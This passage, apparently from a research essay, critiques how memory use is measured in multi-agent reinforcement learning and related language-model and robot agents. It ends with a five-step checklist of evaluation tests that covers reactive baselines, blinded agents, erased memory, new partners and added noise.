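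When memory doesn't help, the task may be easy or the training may be poor. A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so it can do anything a reactive policy can. If it scores lower, something went wrong in training. This clearly happened in the original Overcooked, where nothing is hidden. In one layout, the median difference was 220 points in favour of the reactive agents. In OvercookedV2, the median differences ranged from 61 points against memory to 31 points in its favour, so the result of 0 out of 11 may partly reflect the same problem. The kitchen can also serve as a memory, because an ingredient in the pot shows which recipe a partner has started.

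Hanabi is the clearest case for caution. The recurrent agents scored a median of 0.279 points higher, but the difference was not significant. Tessera and colleagues conclude that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory in this game. The Bayesian Action Decoder, by contrast, benefited from interpreting past actions. The agents in Tessera and colleagues' 2025 experiments could also see the whole discard pile at every step, which left them less to remember. The audit covers only IPPO and MAPPO, which are closely related, and a better algorithm might produce different results in the same scenarios.

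When memory does help, the reason may be unrelated to hidden information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* reports that in several robot tasks, recurrent agents with incomplete observations beat memoryless agents that saw everything. The recurrent networks were better suited to those tasks. Researchers can rule this out by comparing agents of the same design that receive different amounts of information. In the game Battleship, for example, one agent might see only whether its last shot hit, a second might see a chart of all its shots so far, and a third might see the ships themselves. The difference in performance between the first two shows how much a perfect memory would help.

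The dependence measures also have problems. A reactive policy ignores history, so its true history–action relevance is zero. Yet on 3s5z the audit's estimate is 0.07 for a reactive IPPO team, higher than the 0.05 for a recurrent MAPPO team. The estimator compares moments with similar observations, but those observations are seldom identical. Moments with similar histories tend to have observations that are more alike, so history appears to add information. The dependence on history found in all 37 scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the agents remembered anything.

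Private information flow is even harder to interpret. An agent that acts separately chooses using only its own history and observation, so once these are known, its partner's information can't help predict its action. The true value is therefore zero unless the agents share a source of randomness. Positive estimates don't measure a flow of information from one agent to another, but they may still reflect differences between environments. The share of scenarios with a positive result rose from 1 in 5 in Overcooked to 9 in 11 in OvercookedV2, which hides information by design.

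The shuffled baseline doesn't fully correct these errors, because shuffling also breaks the link between actions and current observations. The threshold is also lenient. A measure containing only random error would exceed the average of its shuffled versions about half the time, and a scenario passes if any one of up to four combinations of algorithm and network passes. A stricter rule would require the original value to exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled values.

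Even a perfect estimate of dependence wouldn't show what causes an agent's actions. Tessera and colleagues ran a small test of causation by adding noise to observations in two MPE tasks. The reactive agents' score fell further in the task where their actions depended more on their observations. This would be expected if the agents were using their observations, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

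### Changing the memory itself

A more direct test is to change a trained agent's memory partway through an episode. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) does this with language-model agents that keep notes in files. When an agent loses its earlier context and has to rely on its notes, the test splits the run into three versions that differ only in those notes: one keeps them, one gets blank files, and one gets notes of the same length from a different task. Blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5. Notes from a different task were therefore little better than blank files, and the agents needed the right notes to do well.

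The average score can hide part of the effect of erasing an agent's memory. If, over 100 episodes, the erasure turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the outcomes have changed. The designer should therefore compare matched episodes one by one.

If altering an agent's memory changes the outcome, that doesn't prove the agent was using the fact it was supposed to remember. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested robots that could consult records from an earlier attempt at a colour-memory task. Exact repeats of 388 episodes always ended the same way. When the researchers altered the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer can represent, 11.9 per cent of the outcomes changed. Swapping in a record with a different key fact didn't clearly change outcomes more than swapping in one with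 the same fact. The robots performed close to chance, so they may have had little useful memory to disrupt.

In another test by Luo and colleagues, a robot had to open whichever of two closed drawers it had seen an object in during an earlier episode. It succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time without its memory and 74.3 per cent with it. A robot that was told the correct drawer also succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time, so the remaining failures came from handling the drawer. Scoring the choice of drawer separately from the movement showed that the memory was working perfectly.

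### A checklist

These five tests cover the main ways in which a high score can mislead. Each should use several seeds and compare matched runs.

1. Reactive baseline. Train the same network with its memory reset at every step, and give it a step counter. If it matches the recurrent agent, either the task doesn't need memory or the recurrent agent hasn't learned to use it. An agent with a hand-built record of past observations can help to tell these apart. If the baseline does worse, memory is useful for more than counting steps. A frozen recurrent unit of the kind that Wang and colleagues tested is not a substitute for this baseline, because it still remembers.
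2. Blinded agent. Train a team without observations, once with a step counter and once without. If it scores nearly as well as the normal team, a fixed routine is enough and the score says nothing about handling hidden information. If it fails, the agents need to observe, though not necessarily to remember.
3. Erased memory. In the trained team, replace an agent's memory with a blank one, with one that holds a different key fact, and with one that holds the same fact but comes from another episode. If nothing changes, the agent wasn't relying on its memory at that point. If all three replacements do equal harm, the agent may only be sensitive to disturbance. If the same-fact replacement does much less harm, the agent is using the fact.
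4. New partners. Pair agents from separate training runs. If the score holds up, the team doesn't depend on private conventions. If it drops, retrain the agents from a wider range of starting situations. A gap that closes came from unfamiliar situations, and one that remains probably comes from conventions.
5. Added noise. Disturb the observations by increasing amounts. If the score falls steadily, the agents depend on what they see. If it barely moves, they may be ignoring their observations or using memory to average out the noise. The blinded agent's score helps to distinguish these, because a team that ignores its observations should do no better than a blind one.
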